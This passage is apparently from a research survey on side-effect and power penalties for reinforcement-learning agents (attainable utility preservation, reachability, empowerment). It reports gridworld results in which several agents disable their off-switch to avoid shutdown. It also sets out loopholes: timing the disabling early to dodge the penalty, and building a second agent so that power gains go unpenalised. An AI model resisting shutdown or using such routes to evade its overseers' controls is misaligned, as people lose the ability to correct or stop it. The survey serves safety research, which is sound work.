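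For the robot in the hall with nine other rooms, power is about 0.91 while the door works and 0.5 once it jams, again ignoring walking time. If shutdown ends all rewards, the robot's power is 0 after shutdown, so disabling the off-switch raises the value of every auxiliary reward that can be positive while the robot is running.

AUP's penalty has a direct link to this definition. As a footnote in *Attainable Utility Preservation* points out, the expected penalty can't be smaller than the expected change in power. The reason is that an average of absolute differences is at least as large as the absolute difference of the averages. If rewards depend only on the state and every state has the same average reward, this gives

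$$\mathbb{E}_R\big|Q_R^*(s,a)-Q_R^*(s,\varnothing)\big|\;\ge\;\frac{\gamma^2}{1-\gamma}\,\big|\Delta\text{POWER}\big|,$$

where ΔPOWER is the expected difference in power between the states that follow the action and the no-op. At SafeLife's discount factor of 0.97, a gain of 0.1 in power guarantees an average penalty of at least 3.1, before multiplying by λ.

The guarantee of a minimum penalty applies to an average over many reward functions, so it doesn't cover a penalty based on one auxiliary reward, as in SafeLife. It also requires optimal values. If the values come from learned policies instead, the minimum penalty depends on how much value those policies gain on average, which may be zero even when the agent's power increases.

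AUP penalizes gains as well as losses so that people can still correct the agent. In an example from Turner and colleagues, a factory robot that expects a shutdown could hide. Only a penalty on gains discourages this, because hiding lowers none of the robot's auxiliary values compared with being shut down. The robot gets no penalty for accepting the shutdown, and it has no reason to shut itself down, because AUP would penalize the large loss of ability. *Attainable Utility Preservation* cautions, however, that an AUP agent that accepts its off-switch may still manipulate people if it gains no power by doing so.

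### Which agents disabled the switch?

In Correction, the gridworld with the off-switch, the episode ends after two steps unless the agent disables the switch. A yellow indicator appears one step before shutdown. The agent can't reach the goal in two steps, so the best outcome is for it to leave the switch alone and fail the task.

| Agent | Compares its action with | Counts | Disabled the switch? |
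|---|---|---|---|
| Standard Q-learner | nothing | – | yes |
| Model-free AUP | one no-op | gains and losses | yes |
| AUP with planning | no-ops up to step nine | gains and losses | no |
| Inaction AUP | never having acted | gains and losses | no |
| Starting state AUP | the starting state | gains and losses | yes |
| Decrease AUP | no-ops up to step nine | losses | yes |
| Relative reachability | never having acted | losses | yes |

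Decrease AUP and RR disabled the switch because staying on doesn't reduce any auxiliary value. Model-free AUP also penalizes gains, but it still disabled the switch because of its baseline. It left the switch alone only when λ was above 1. At that level, reaching the goal is no longer worthwhile, so the agent had no use for the extra time.

An agent that never does anything would also pass Correction. The two AUP agents that passed are more impressive because they completed the task in other levels.

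Krakovna and colleagues ran their own test in the same level. With the inaction baseline, agents penalized with RR or attainable utility disabled the switch when the penalty counted only decreases and left it alone when the penalty used absolute differences. Agents penalized with the older unreachability measure also left it alone, because an agent that stays on can no longer reach the baseline state, in which it is off. This separate implementation confirms that it matters whether the penalty counts gains. But the result didn't hold in another gridworld, where an interrupted agent gets stuck and the episode continues, so it depends on how the designer models shutdown.

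The two groups got different results with the starting state baseline. Every DeepMind agent with that baseline left the switch alone, probably because disabling it is irreversible, while Turner and colleagues' agent disabled it. Different penalty weights may explain this. Turner and colleagues' agent also left the switch alone when its penalty weight, λ, was above 1, and the DeepMind researchers tried weights up to 300.

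DeepMind has no results for the stepwise baseline in this level because its method for computing rollouts assumes a deterministic environment, and this level isn't deterministic. The evidence that rollouts fix AUP therefore comes from one group's planner, which had a perfect model.

### Accurate values can hide the gain

Turner and colleagues explain Model-free AUP's failure with a simpler example. The only auxiliary reward is 1 for every step the agent is on. The agent is shut down permanently unless it disables the off-switch at step 1 or step 2.

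If the agent disables the switch at step 1, it collects a reward of 1 at every step, for a value of 1/(1 − γ). If it does nothing at step 1, it is still on at step 2 and can disable the switch then, as the best policy for this auxiliary reward would. The agent collects the same rewards either way, so disabling the switch at step 1 gets no penalty.

Under the example's rules, an agent that waits is on at step 1 and every later step, so it loses no reward by waiting and the difference is 0. The 2019 paper instead gives the value of waiting as γ/(1 − γ), which would make the difference 1, and Turner's thesis repeats that figure. Correcting it makes the argument slightly stronger, because the one-step comparison then misses the gain completely.

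The penalty depends on when the agent disables the switch. At step 2, doing nothing leads to shutdown, so disabling the switch produces a gain of γ/(1 − γ), or 249 at the paper's discount factor of 0.996. The agent can avoid this penalty by disabling the switch one step earlier. Turner later pointed out that if the designers plan to shut an agent down in five minutes, the agent gets almost no penalty for preventing the shutdown now.

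The problem goes beyond off-switches. An optimal value already reflects everything the agent could gain later by acting optimally, including resources it doesn't have yet. Taking those resources now doesn't raise the value much if the agent could just as well take them one step later.

Now suppose the auxiliary values come from a policy that isn't optimal. If the agent waits at step 1, this policy disables the switch at step 2 with probability p. Both choices give the agent a reward of 1 at each of the first two steps, and they differ only from step 3 on. Disabling the switch at step 1 therefore shows a gain of

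$$Q^\pi(s_1,\text{disable})-Q^\pi(s_1,\varnothing)=\frac{\gamma^2(1-p)}{1-\gamma}.$$

At γ = 0.996, this equals 0 when p = 1, about 25 when p = 0.9, and about 248 when p = 0. The gain shows up with a less able auxiliary policy because that policy might have missed its last chance to stay on.

Whether 25 is enough depends on the form of the penalty. The 2019 form divides by the value of waiting, which is about 225 when p = 0.9. At the default λ, the penalty is then only 0.07, less than the 0.33 the agent gains by finishing the level. If survival were the only auxiliary reward, the penalty would exceed that gain only when p was below about two thirds.

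Q-learning, which Model-free AUP used, pushes p towards 1 because its target uses the value of the best next action. The agent moved at random for 4,000 episodes, so it would have tried waiting and then disabling the switch about 160 times, if that sequence takes one particular action at each of the two steps. If it had never tried the sequence, its table would have shown waiting as leading only to shutdown, and the gain would have looked large. The agent therefore probably failed Correction because it had learned its auxiliary values well.

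### Rollouts and late shutdowns

The planning agent avoids the problem by comparing the two branches after the shutdown should have happened. In one branch, the agent disables the switch and then does nothing until step nine, when the auxiliary value is about 250. In the other, it does nothing throughout and is off by step nine, when the auxiliary value is about 0. The auxiliary policy's skill with the switch no longer matters because it is too late to use the switch. Even if learning had produced only half the right value for staying on, the estimated gain would still be about 125.

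This works only if the rollout extends past the shutdown. Turner and colleagues compare the branches at one time step, so a shutdown planned for step 50 would have no effect on a nine-step comparison. Krakovna and colleagues propose comparing them at every step and giving later steps less weight:

$$RV_x(s)=(1-\gamma)\sum_{k=0}^{\infty}\gamma^k\,V_x(s_k),$$

where s_k is the state after k no-ops. If m no-ops lead to shutdown, disabling the switch early raises this rollout value by γᵐ/(1 − γ). At a discount factor of 0.99, the gain is 90 for a shutdown after 10 steps, 37 after 100, and 0.7 after 500. A robot that acts ten times a second takes 500 steps in less than a minute, so the penalty could still be close to zero for a shutdown that its designers consider imminent.

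Rollouts also require a model that predicts the shutdown. If a learned model's training data contained no shutdowns, it may predict that the agent stays on in both branches, and the gain disappears again.

### Gains that the auxiliary policy can't use

A poor auxiliary policy has the opposite effect when the agent acquires something that takes skill to use. Suppose someone offers the agent a password for a second computer, and the offer expires after one step. The auxiliary reward is 1 for each later step on which the agent uses that computer. An ideal auxiliary policy would use it on every step, so accepting the password would increase the auxiliary value by γ/(1 − γ), or 249. If the learned policy uses the computer on only a fraction u of the steps, the learned gain is 249u.

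In the next table, p and u have the same value, which roughly measures how skilled the auxiliary policy is. The comparison is one-step, with γ = 0.996.

| Skill of the auxiliary policy | Apparent gain from disabling the switch | Apparent gain from accepting the password |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 248 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 223 | 25 |
| 0.5 | 124 | 125 |
| 0.9 | 25 | 224 |
| 1 | 0 | 249 |

More training makes the penalty better at detecting the gain from the password and worse at detecting the gain from the switch. With optimal values, the penalty detects the password gain only because the offer expires. If the agent could accept the offer at any time, waiting one step would barely reduce its expected return, and the penalty would miss this gain too.

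The distinction matters for SafeLife, because PPO trains its critic (the network that estimates values) on what the current policy collects. For a fixed policy π, an accurate critic satisfies

$$Q^\pi(s,a)=R(s)+\gamma\sum_{s'}p(s'|s,a)\sum_{a'}\pi(a'|s')\,Q^\pi(s',a').$$

Even a perfect critic therefore gives the value of its own policy, not the optimal value. Write the shortfall as g(s,a) = Q\*(s,a) − Q^π(s,a), which is never negative. The learned difference is then

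$$\big[Q^*(s,a)-Q^*(s,\varnothing)\big]-\big[g(s,a)-g(s,\varnothing)\big].$$

If the policy falls further short after the no-op, as with the switch, the action looks better than it is. If it falls further short after the action, as with the password, a real gain looks smaller or disappears. Correcting either effect requires improving the policy. More data for the critic won't help, because the critic already estimates the policy's value correctly.

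A simpler failure is also possible if no training level contained anything like the password. The critic's estimate is then an extrapolation and may not even match what its own policy would achieve. Noise in the estimate can still produce a penalty for accepting the password, but it would do the same for harmless actions, so the agent has no particular reason to refuse.

### Should the penalty measure the ideal agent or the actual one?

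If power means what an ideal agent could do, values from a mediocre policy are a flawed measure of it. Designers who want a warning before the agent becomes dangerous have good reason to define power this way, because a penalty that starts only after the agent has mastered the second computer comes too late. The lower bound on AUP's expected penalty also relies on optimal values.

Arguably, a penalty should depend on what the actual agent can do, not on what an ideal agent could do. A password that the agent can't use doesn't make it more dangerous today. An ideal agent might exploit almost any object, so a penalty based on ideal use could keep the actual agent from touching anything. Learned values even seem more sensible than optimal ones in the case of the off-switch, because disabling it now makes an agent more likely to stay on if it would otherwise have a 10% chance of shutting down.

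Both arguments change if the agent keeps learning after its designers have fixed the penalty. Suppose the auxiliary policy has a skill of 0.1 when training on the auxiliary rewards stops, and the agent later reaches a skill of 1. The designers could keep the old values or update them as the agent improves.

| Action | Frozen values | Fully updated values | Optimal values with rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|
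| Disable the switch | 223 | 0 | about 250 |
| Accept the password | 25 | 249 | about 250 |

Frozen values keep most of the penalty for disabling the switch but badly understate the penalty for the password. Updated values do the reverse. Measuring what the actual agent can do therefore helps only if its abilities stay roughly constant, or if the designers add rollouts and keep the values up to date.

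Updating the value functions may also come too late. Once the agent has the password, the stepwise baseline includes it, because the agent keeps the password whether it acts or not, so the agent never gets a penalty for the original gain. In training, the agent may face the same offer again in the next episode, with better value estimates, but a deployed agent might get the offer only once.

The argument for measuring actual ability has another weakness in the SafeLife design. The task policy could learn to use a tool that the separate auxiliary policy never did, and the penalty would then understate what the agent can do, even if nothing changed after training.

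Imperfect agents may seek power too. Turner's thesis shows that for most reward functions, optimal policies tend to seek power and avoid deactivation, then extends the result to a wide range of decision-making procedures that aren't optimal. The extension relies on retargetability, which roughly means that changing an agent's goal can redirect it to different outcomes. If more of those outcomes require the agent to stay on, more of its possible goals lead it to stay on. The thesis applies this reasoning to policies learned in the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*. These results suggest that the measurement problem arises well before an agent is optimal, but they don't fix it, because they concern what agents tend to choose.

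An appendix to the thesis covers suboptimal power. One natural definition replaces V\* in the formula for power with the value of the policy the agent would actually follow for each reward. A learned AUP penalty with many auxiliary rewards measures something close to this.

More recent work has developed measures of this kind for people. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025) proposes a measure of human power that is sensitive to bounded rationality, meaning that people don't always find or carry out the best plan. For a fully rational person making a single choice, it reduces to

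$$W=\log_2\sum_s\max_a P(s|a)^\zeta,$$

where P(s|a) is the probability that action a leads to outcome s, and ζ is a parameter that sets how strongly reliability counts. With ζ = 1, a person who can reliably bring about any of four outcomes has a power of 2 bits. If mistakes mean that the person achieves each intended outcome only half the time, the four terms drop to 0.5 and power drops to 1 bit.

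*A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) contrasts its measure of a person's power with empowerment, which corresponds to fully rational actors. The paper's measure falls as the person becomes less rational. It is based on a policy that aims at particular goals, whereas the policy that maximizes empowerment usually varies its actions a lot and has no practical use.

Both works are about people's power. A legal right that nobody knows how to exercise gives people little power, so it makes sense to count only what they can use. Counting this way is riskier for an agent under a penalty, because the measure leaves out a dangerous tool until the agent has learned to use it.

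### Building a second agent

Even a penalty computed from exact values can't prevent every gain in power. *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated* (Stuart Armstrong, 2020) shows how an agent could escape the penalty by building another agent. Its main example is a gridworld with two buttons. The agent's task is to have a robot press the blue button, and the only auxiliary reward is for pressing the red one. With the stepwise baseline, the agent can proceed as follows.

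1. It assembles a second robot from parts lying nearby. Its own best route to the red button stays the same, so it gets no penalty.
2. It programs the second robot to wait two turns and then pursue the task without restrictions.
3. It gives the second robot legs and switches it on. The agent could still walk straight to the red button during the two turns, so its auxiliary value stays the same.
4. It does nothing from then on. A no-op never gets a penalty, whatever the second robot does.

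In *Appendix*, a companion post, the second robot becomes far more powerful than the first. The level has alcoves that permanently give any robot the ability to teleport, and a robot can reach the red button only by teleporting. The agent's auxiliary value therefore depends on its distance from the nearest alcove. Without a second robot, the agent zigzags down the corridor to stay exactly two moves from an alcove. When there is a second robot, the agent stays put while that robot walks into an alcove and teleports to the blue button.

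Rollouts don't necessarily help, because the agent can program the second robot to preserve the agent's auxiliary value as long as the agent follows the policy used in the rollouts, and to act without that constraint otherwise. This fails if the rollouts consist of no-ops and the agent does nothing, since the second robot can't tell the two situations apart. But Armstrong argues that the comparison then becomes an inaction baseline that starts at the same time as the second robot.

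He finds that under an inaction baseline, the agent can use a second robot to get around limits on gaining ability but not limits on losing it. To avoid a penalty for a loss, the agent must still be able to do what it could do before, by itself or by giving orders, but it can avoid a penalty for a gain as long as the new ability isn't its own. This undermines AUP's purpose more than RR's, because AUP is supposed to limit the agent's power.

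Armstrong argues that including the second robot's power in the penalty would require someone to first define what counts as a second agent. A machine that rolls straight to the blue button needn't have goals or a policy, and could be as simple as a boulder. The agent could also do without a machine by removing its own ability to turn while walking. It could then walk right past the red button without ever becoming better able to press it. In general, a penalty based on what the agent could do in future gives it a reason to restrict its own future actions.

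Learned values could make the loophole easier to use. With exact values, the agent has to design the second robot carefully so that the auxiliary values stay constant. A critic trained without a second robot may assign no value to one, so even a careless design could avoid the penalty. Inaccurate values might also penalize the construction by accident, but the agent's designers couldn't rely on that.

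The replies to Armstrong's posts mostly accept the objection. One calls it "the primary remaining open challenge in impact measurement". Another notes that the penalty can't distinguish a second robot from a person, so removing the no-op comparison to close the loophole would give the agent a reason to stop people from getting good at the auxiliary goals. The same commenter expects that complex environments will require measures with more specific knowledge built in, such as rules about who is responsible for what. A further reply rejects this because simple measures have already worked in complex environments.

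### Turner's proposals for very capable agents

Turner proposed changes to AUP in February 2020, aimed at agents that can compute optimal values exactly. His starting point was a conjecture that agents cause catastrophes mainly because they seek power. A capable agent might gain power over people without raising its auxiliary values, for example by building a machine that limits it whenever it pursues an auxiliary goal. He therefore made four changes:

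- The primary reward replaces the auxiliary rewards, since an agent seeks power in order to do better at its own goal.
- The penalty ignores the reward from the current step and compares only the values of the states that follow.
- It counts only gains, so the agent can choose a cautious plan that lowers its own prospects.
- It divides the gain by what the agent would lose by waiting one step. Small gains can then still get a noticeable penalty.

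The resulting penalty is

$$\lambda\,\frac{\max\big(\mathbb{E}[V_R^*(s_a)]-\mathbb{E}[V_R^*(s_\varnothing)],\,0\big)}{V_R^*(s)-Q_R^*(s,\varnothing)},$$

where s_a and s_∅ are the states that follow the action and the no-op. In Correction, the agent disabled the switch only when λ was at most 0.125, compared with 1 for the one-step version of AUP.

This improvement doesn't show that the new penalty detects the danger of disabling the switch. When a step gives no reward, Q\*(s,a) is γ times the expected value of the next state. If the action is also optimal, the numerator is 1/γ times the denominator, so the penalty is λ/γ. Every optimal step towards a distant reward gets this penalty, whether the agent disables a switch or walks across an empty room. Turner himself attributes the penalty in Correction to following the best policy before reaching the goal.

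The new scaling would also make learned values much harder to use. Suppose the goal is ten steps away and gives a reward of 1, with a discount factor of 0.996. Waiting one step reduces the agent's value by about 0.004. An error of that size is only about 0.4% of the value, but in either of the two estimates it could double the denominator or reduce it to zero.

Armstrong found a way around this version too. Suppose the agent needs N turns to build a second agent. It arranges that if construction finishes on time, the second agent holds the first agent back for one turn before pursuing the task. If construction finishes one turn late, the second agent starts the task immediately. Continuing to build then shows no gain in expected value over a no-op, which delays construction by one turn. Turner broadly agreed that an agent could defeat the penalty by restricting its own future actions, and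 wondered whether some other design would remove the incentive.

Penalizing the agent's power to achieve its primary goal also removes much of the original protection against side effects. One reader gave the example of an agent that earns reward by designing new viruses in a laboratory. It would get a penalty for reading biology textbooks, because they make it better at its job. But it would get no penalty for carelessly letting a virus escape and causing a pandemic, unless the pandemic also made it better at designing viruses.

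## Which other learning methods could give better estimates of ability?

Other learning methods address most of the problems that weaken AUP and RR, including noise, the amount of training needed to learn many goals, and the need for a full reachability table. But researchers seem to have tested only two of these methods on side effects, one in 2019 and one in 2020.

| Method | Problem it addresses | Tested on side effects? |
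|---|---|---|
| Advantage over the no-op | noise in small differences | no |
| Ensemble of networks | noise, and not knowing which estimates to trust | no |
| Forward-backward representation | a separate network for every goal | no |
| Learned potential | a reachability table that is too large | yes, in one small gridworld |
| Separate safe agent | the need for auxiliary values | yes, in SafeLife |
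| Empowerment estimates from text | states that nobody can list | no |

### Learning the difference directly

Turner and colleagues suggested learning an action's advantage over the no-op directly, but they gave no algorithm. One simple version splits each auxiliary Q-function into two parts,

$$Q(s,a)=U(s)+A(s,a),\qquad A(s,\varnothing)=0,$$

where U is the value of the no-op and A is the advantage over it. The penalty then depends only on |A(s,a)|.

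The split can reduce the error only if training treats the two parts differently. In a table, the split alone would leave A with the same error as the difference between the two Q-values. The designer could, for example, add a small term to the training loss that discourages large advantages, so that the network estimates a large effect only where the data strongly support one. Harmless steps would then get smaller false penalties, but the penalties for rare kinds of damage would shrink too, because the network would have few examples to outweigh the added term.

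A designer with a simulator could get better estimates by copying a level, taking the action in one copy and the no-op in the other, and giving both copies the same random events from then on. The difference in auxiliary reward between the copies is a direct sample of A. Suppose the total reward in each copy has a standard deviation of 5. If the two totals are independent, their difference has a standard deviation of 7.1. If the shared events give the totals a correlation of 0.9, that standard deviation falls to 2.2, and the designer needs a tenth as many samples for the same accuracy.

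### What a designer could do with an ensemble

An ensemble is a group of networks that learn the same values from different starting weights or different samples of the data. Their estimates tend to be similar where there were plenty of training examples and to differ elsewhere. *Epistemically-guided forward-backward exploration* (2025) uses these differences to choose where an agent should explore, and reports that the agent needs less experience than with other exploration methods. Nobody seems to have tried an ensemble with AUP or RR.

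The simplest way to use an ensemble would be to average the networks' signed differences before taking the absolute value. If the errors are independent, the false penalty for a harmless action falls from 1.13σ to 1.13σ/√K with K networks, or about 0.36σ with ten. Adding auxiliary rewards doesn't have this effect. The SafeLife sweep with up to eight auxiliary rewards came close to using an ensemble by accident, since all its rewards were multiples of one encoder output. Rescaling the networks' outputs and averaging them before taking the absolute value would be an easy experiment.

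The designer could also use the spread between the networks. The next table uses invented numbers to compare subtracting the spread from the penalty (stopping at zero) with adding it.

| Action | Average difference | Spread | Subtract the spread | Add the spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary step | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Breaking a familiar vase | 8 | 0.5 | 7.5 | 8.5 |
| Opening an unfamiliar door | 1 | 4 | 0 | 5 |

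Subtracting the spread removes the false penalty for the step, but the agent can then open the door without a penalty even if the door locks behind it. Adding the spread keeps the agent away from the door, and may also discourage it from accepting a powerful tool that its auxiliary policy can't use yet. But an agent that avoids everything unfamiliar never collects the data that would reduce the spread. A designer could avoid this by sending the agent towards uncertain states in a simulator and adding the spread only after training, or by having the agent ask a person before it acts.

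An ensemble can't detect errors that all its networks share. If no training level contained a door that locks, ten networks could all predict that doors are harmless.

### One model for many goals

In SafeLife, each auxiliary reward needed its own network and a million training steps. Successor features and forward-backward representations avoid this by first learning where the agent will go and then applying the rewards.

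Both build on the successor measure, the expected discounted number of times the agent visits each state after a given first action. Suppose the robot in the two-room flat follows a policy of going to the kitchen and staying there. With a discount factor of 0.9, its expected discounted visits from the next step on are as follows.

| First action | Hall, whole | Kitchen, whole | Hall, broken | Kitchen, broken |
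|---|---|---|---|---|
| No-op | 1 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Walk to kitchen | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Knock over vase | 0 | 0 | 1 | 9 |

To value an auxiliary reward, we multiply each state's visits by its reward and add the results. The kitchen reward gives 9, 10 and 9. The visits start one step from now, so we multiply these by 0.9, which gives the earlier Q-values of 8.1, 9 and 8.1. The reward for a whole vase gives 10, 10 and 0. Multiplying these by 0.9 and adding the 1 that the robot receives now gives 10, 10 and 1. We can therefore use one table for both rewards, but only because the same policy happens to be best for both.

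Successor features compress the table by describing each state with a list of features, such as whether the vase is whole, and predicting the discounted total of each feature. This covers any reward that is a weighted sum of the features. Forward-backward (FB) representations don't need the designer to assume such a sum. As *Behavioral Foundation Models for Quality Diversity* (2026) explains, they approximate the successor measure with two networks:

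$$M^{\pi_z}(s,a,s')\approx F(s,a,z)^\top B(s')\,\rho(s').$$

The forward network F outputs a list of numbers summarizing where the agent is heading, and the backward network B outputs one summarizing the state it might reach. The formula takes the dot product of the two lists, as the UVFA did for reachability. ρ(s′) is how common s′ is in the training data, and z is another list of numbers, which selects a policy.

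The networks learn from experience without any rewards. If m(s,a,s′) stands for the dot product of F(s,a,z) and B(s′), training minimizes the following quantity, which comes from *Improving Zero-Shot Offline RL via Behavioral Task Sampling* (2026):

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\big(m(s_t,a_t,s')-\gamma\,\bar m(s_{t+1},a_{t+1},s')\big)^2\Big]-2\,\mathbb{E}\big[m(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1})\big].$$

The first term pulls the prediction for a randomly drawn state s′ towards the discounted prediction from one step later. The second raises the prediction for the state that actually came next. Here a_{t+1} is the action the policy would choose next, and the bar marks a prediction from copies of the networks that stay fixed during the update.

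When a designer supplies a new reward r, the agent computes z_r, the average of r(s)B(s) over states in its data. Its policy for that reward picks the action with the highest F(s,a,z_r)ᵀz_r. No further training is necessary. An AUP penalty could use the same networks, with one term per auxiliary reward:

$$\gamma\,\Big|\big[F(s,a,z_i)-F(s,\varnothing,z_i)\big]^\top z_i\Big|.$$

Thirty auxiliary rewards would then need thirty lists of numbers instead of thirty networks, but nobody seems to have tested this.

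The compression introduces its own errors. *A Unified Framework for Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) distinguishes errors in representing the reward from errors caused by limited network capacity and data. Either could hide a side effect. If no entry in the lists depends on the vase, breaking it gets no penalty. A reward with an independent random number for every state would lose most of its detail. *Can We Really Learn One Representation to Optimize All Rewards?* (2026) points out another difficulty, that F determines the policy whose future F has to predict, and proposes a simpler method.

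On benchmarks, FB does well at some goals and almost completely fails at others. The ExORL benchmark gives an agent a fixed set of exploratory data and then tests it on simulated control tasks. The maximum score is 1,000 for the walker tasks and 250 for the robot-arm tasks, which have shorter episodes. The table shows results from *Towards Robust Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025), which proposes a method called BREEZE.

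| Task | FB | BREEZE |
|---|---|---|
| Walker: walk | 918 | 907 |
| Walker: stand | 834 | 938 |
| Walker: run | 357 | 320 |
| Walker: flip | 535 | 606 |
| Robot arm: reach top right | 75 | 108 |
| Robot arm: reach top left | 4 | 68 |

*On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports scores of 821 for FB on walking and 928 on standing, so the scores can differ by almost 100 points between studies. Both works also report scores from the point in training when the agent did best, which makes the results look better than a designer could expect without access to the test scores.

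These scores measure how well the agent behaves, which depends on ranking actions correctly. A penalty also depends on how much an action's value differs from the no-op's, and a high score doesn't guarantee that this difference is estimated accurately. Low scores are clearer evidence of a problem. An FB agent that scores 4 at reaching the top left has almost no value to lose there, so an accurate estimate of that value would give almost no penalty for permanently blocking the top left.

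### Learning what is hard to undo

A penalty on irreversible change may not need values at all. Rahaman, Wolf and colleagues (2019), in *Learning the Arrow of Time*, train a network to give each state a single number h(s), which they call a potential. They let an agent move at random and train h to rise from each state to the next, while discouraging large changes in either direction:

$$\max_h\;\mathbb{E}\big[h(s_{t+1})-h(s_t)\big]-c\,\mathbb{E}\big[(h(s_{t+1})-h(s_t))^2\big].$$

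A two-state example shows why this detects irreversibility. Suppose a fraction p of the agent's moves go from the first state to the second, and the rest go back. The best difference in potential is (2p − 1)/(2c). This is 0 if the agent moves equally often in both directions, and reaches its maximum of 1/(2c) if the agent never moves back. If one move in ten goes back, the difference is 80% of the maximum.

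The side-effect penalty is the rise in potential at each step, multiplied by a weight β, and falls in potential don't count:

$$\hat r_t=r_t-\beta\max\big(h(s_t)-h(s_{t-1}),\,0\big).$$

In a 7 × 7 gridworld with a vase in about half the cells, h rose by roughly the same amount each time the agent broke a vase and stayed level when the agent only walked around. An agent that had broken one vase would therefore still get a penalty for breaking the next. In Sokoban, h rose sharply when the agent pushed a box against a wall.

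Rahaman and colleagues then used the potential as a penalty in the vase world. The agent broke fewer vases but reached its goal less often. They didn't check that every goal was reachable without breaking a vase, and with so many vases, some probably weren't. But the agent lost 4 points for breaking a vase and 10 for running out of time, so a well-trained agent should have broken one when it had no other route. Incomplete learning may therefore explain some of the missed goals.

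The potential depends on what a random agent can undo. If a door locks when pushed and opens only with an eight-digit code, a random agent will almost never reopen it, so locking it looks permanent even if the trained agent knows the code. Training on skilled behaviour has the opposite risk. Rahaman and colleagues note that data from someone who repairs pottery could teach the network that broken vases tend to become whole.

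The penalty also isn't measured against a no-op, so it includes changes the agent didn't cause. In another experiment, tomato plants dried out unless the agent watered them, and h rose as they dried. When the researchers added a clock to the state in the vase world, h rose with the clock. Subtracting the rise a no-op would have produced might fix both problems, but they didn't test this.

An off-switch could be a more serious problem. Random behaviour would produce shutdowns but no restarts, so h would probably be higher after a shutdown. The penalty would then give the agent a reason to stay on.

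### Replacing auxiliary values with a safe agent

Miret and colleagues use no auxiliary values. Their separate safe agent ignores the task and learns with PPO to keep down a side-effect measure that SafeLife can report after every step. The task agent minimizes

$$L_{\text{task}}+\beta\,D(\pi_{\text{task}},\pi_{\text{safe}}),$$

where L_task is its usual PPO loss and D is a distance between the two agents' action probabilities. In one version, D is the Jensen–Shannon distance, which runs from 0 for identical probabilities to log 2, or about 0.69, for agents that never choose the same action.

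The main advantage is that one safe agent can guide several task agents. The researchers trained a safe agent to avoid side effects in prune-still levels, then used it in append-dynamic levels without retraining it. They did the same with another safe agent, moving it from append-still to prune-dynamic. "Still" levels change only when the agent acts, while "dynamic" levels also change by themselves. The transferred safe agents mostly did as well as new ones, although in append-dynamic, task agents finished faster with a newly trained safe agent. In prune-dynamic, an agent with a direct penalty on the same side-effect measure failed to learn the task, while every agent guided by a safe agent learned it. In the other tasks, the direct penalty did about as well. The reported scores are probably somewhat too good, because the researchers used the 100 test levels to choose which policy to report.

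However, someone has to define the side-effect measure. SafeLife has one because its designers decided which cells matter. For a household robot, someone would have to write a measure that lists the vase, the carpet and the cat, and AUP and RR were meant to make such a list unnecessary. The measure would also have to include gains in power, or the safe agent would have no reason to avoid them.

The distance between action probabilities is also a crude measure of harm. If the safe agent always stands still, a task agent that is certain to walk right and one that is certain to destroy a green pattern both get the maximum distance of 0.69. If the safe agent is equally likely to stand still or make any of the four moves, the distance for walking right falls to 0.42. So the penalty depends on how varied the safe agent's behaviour is, even when that agent avoids all side effects.

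### Estimates for language-model agents

For agents that browse websites or use software through text, recent work has mostly estimated empowerment instead of attainable utility. Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents*, measure how much an agent's choice of action reveals about a later state:

$$\mathcal{E}=\mathbb{E}\left[\log\frac{P(s_*\,|\,s,a)}{P(s_*\,|\,s)}\right].$$

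Here s\* is a randomly chosen future state, with nearer states more likely. If knowing the action doesn't improve the prediction of s\*, empowerment is zero. The method, called EELMA, turns each text observation into a list of numbers and trains networks to match future observations to their starting points. It computes one score with the action and one without it, and subtracts the second from the first. Like AUP, it relies on a difference between two learned quantities. Some of its estimates are negative, although true empowerment can't be.

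Song and colleagues checked the method in text versions of a gridworld and the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, where they could compute the true values. The rank correlation between the estimates and the true values was 0.80 to 0.94. The estimates were less reliable when a language model reworded the observations. In one Tower of Hanoi comparison, the average estimate fell from 0.223 bits to 0.025 bits with rewording, while the true value was 0.295 bits.

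No true values exist for real websites, so empowerment was compared with task success instead. The correlation was between 0.83 and 0.94 in three of four website domains, but the shopping domain showed no clear relationship. In a customer-service test where all the agents mostly failed, the weaker models had higher empowerment because they made up many different invalid commands and got many different error messages.

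The result most relevant to power comes from a shopping site's administration panel, where the agent had to find a username and password on a hidden page and log in before it could do its task. Typing valid login details had an average estimated empowerment of 0.268 bits, compared with −0.094 for invalid ones, although the estimator was given no information that logging in mattered. Song and colleagues suggest using such estimates to screen and monitor agents, but they did not use them as a penalty.

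A penalty on this measure would have a loophole. Empowerment in a given state can't exceed the uncertainty about which action the agent will take there. An agent that logs in half the time can score up to 1 bit, while an agent that always logs in scores 0 because its action is already certain. The second agent would therefore receive a smaller penalty, even though it gains access more often. AUP doesn't have this problem because it compares the action with a no-op, even if the agent would never choose the no-op.

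Other researchers want agents to increase people's power instead of limiting their own. Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025), in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, trained a coding assistant to write only the predictable part of a program and stop where the programmer has a real choice to make. To find that point, they take the longest stretch of human-written code to which a language model assigns a high enough probability. In a study, 18 participants preferred this assistant to a strong alternative 78% of the time. This result supports the training method but doesn't show how accurately it estimates empowerment.

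*A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* is closer to the two penalties. It scores each of a person's possible goals by the discounted probability that the person will reach it, a measure it describes as a hybrid of reachability and attainable utility. The agent would maximize a combination of these scores. Computing them requires a model of how people behave. The paper leaves scalable estimation and experiments to a companion paper.
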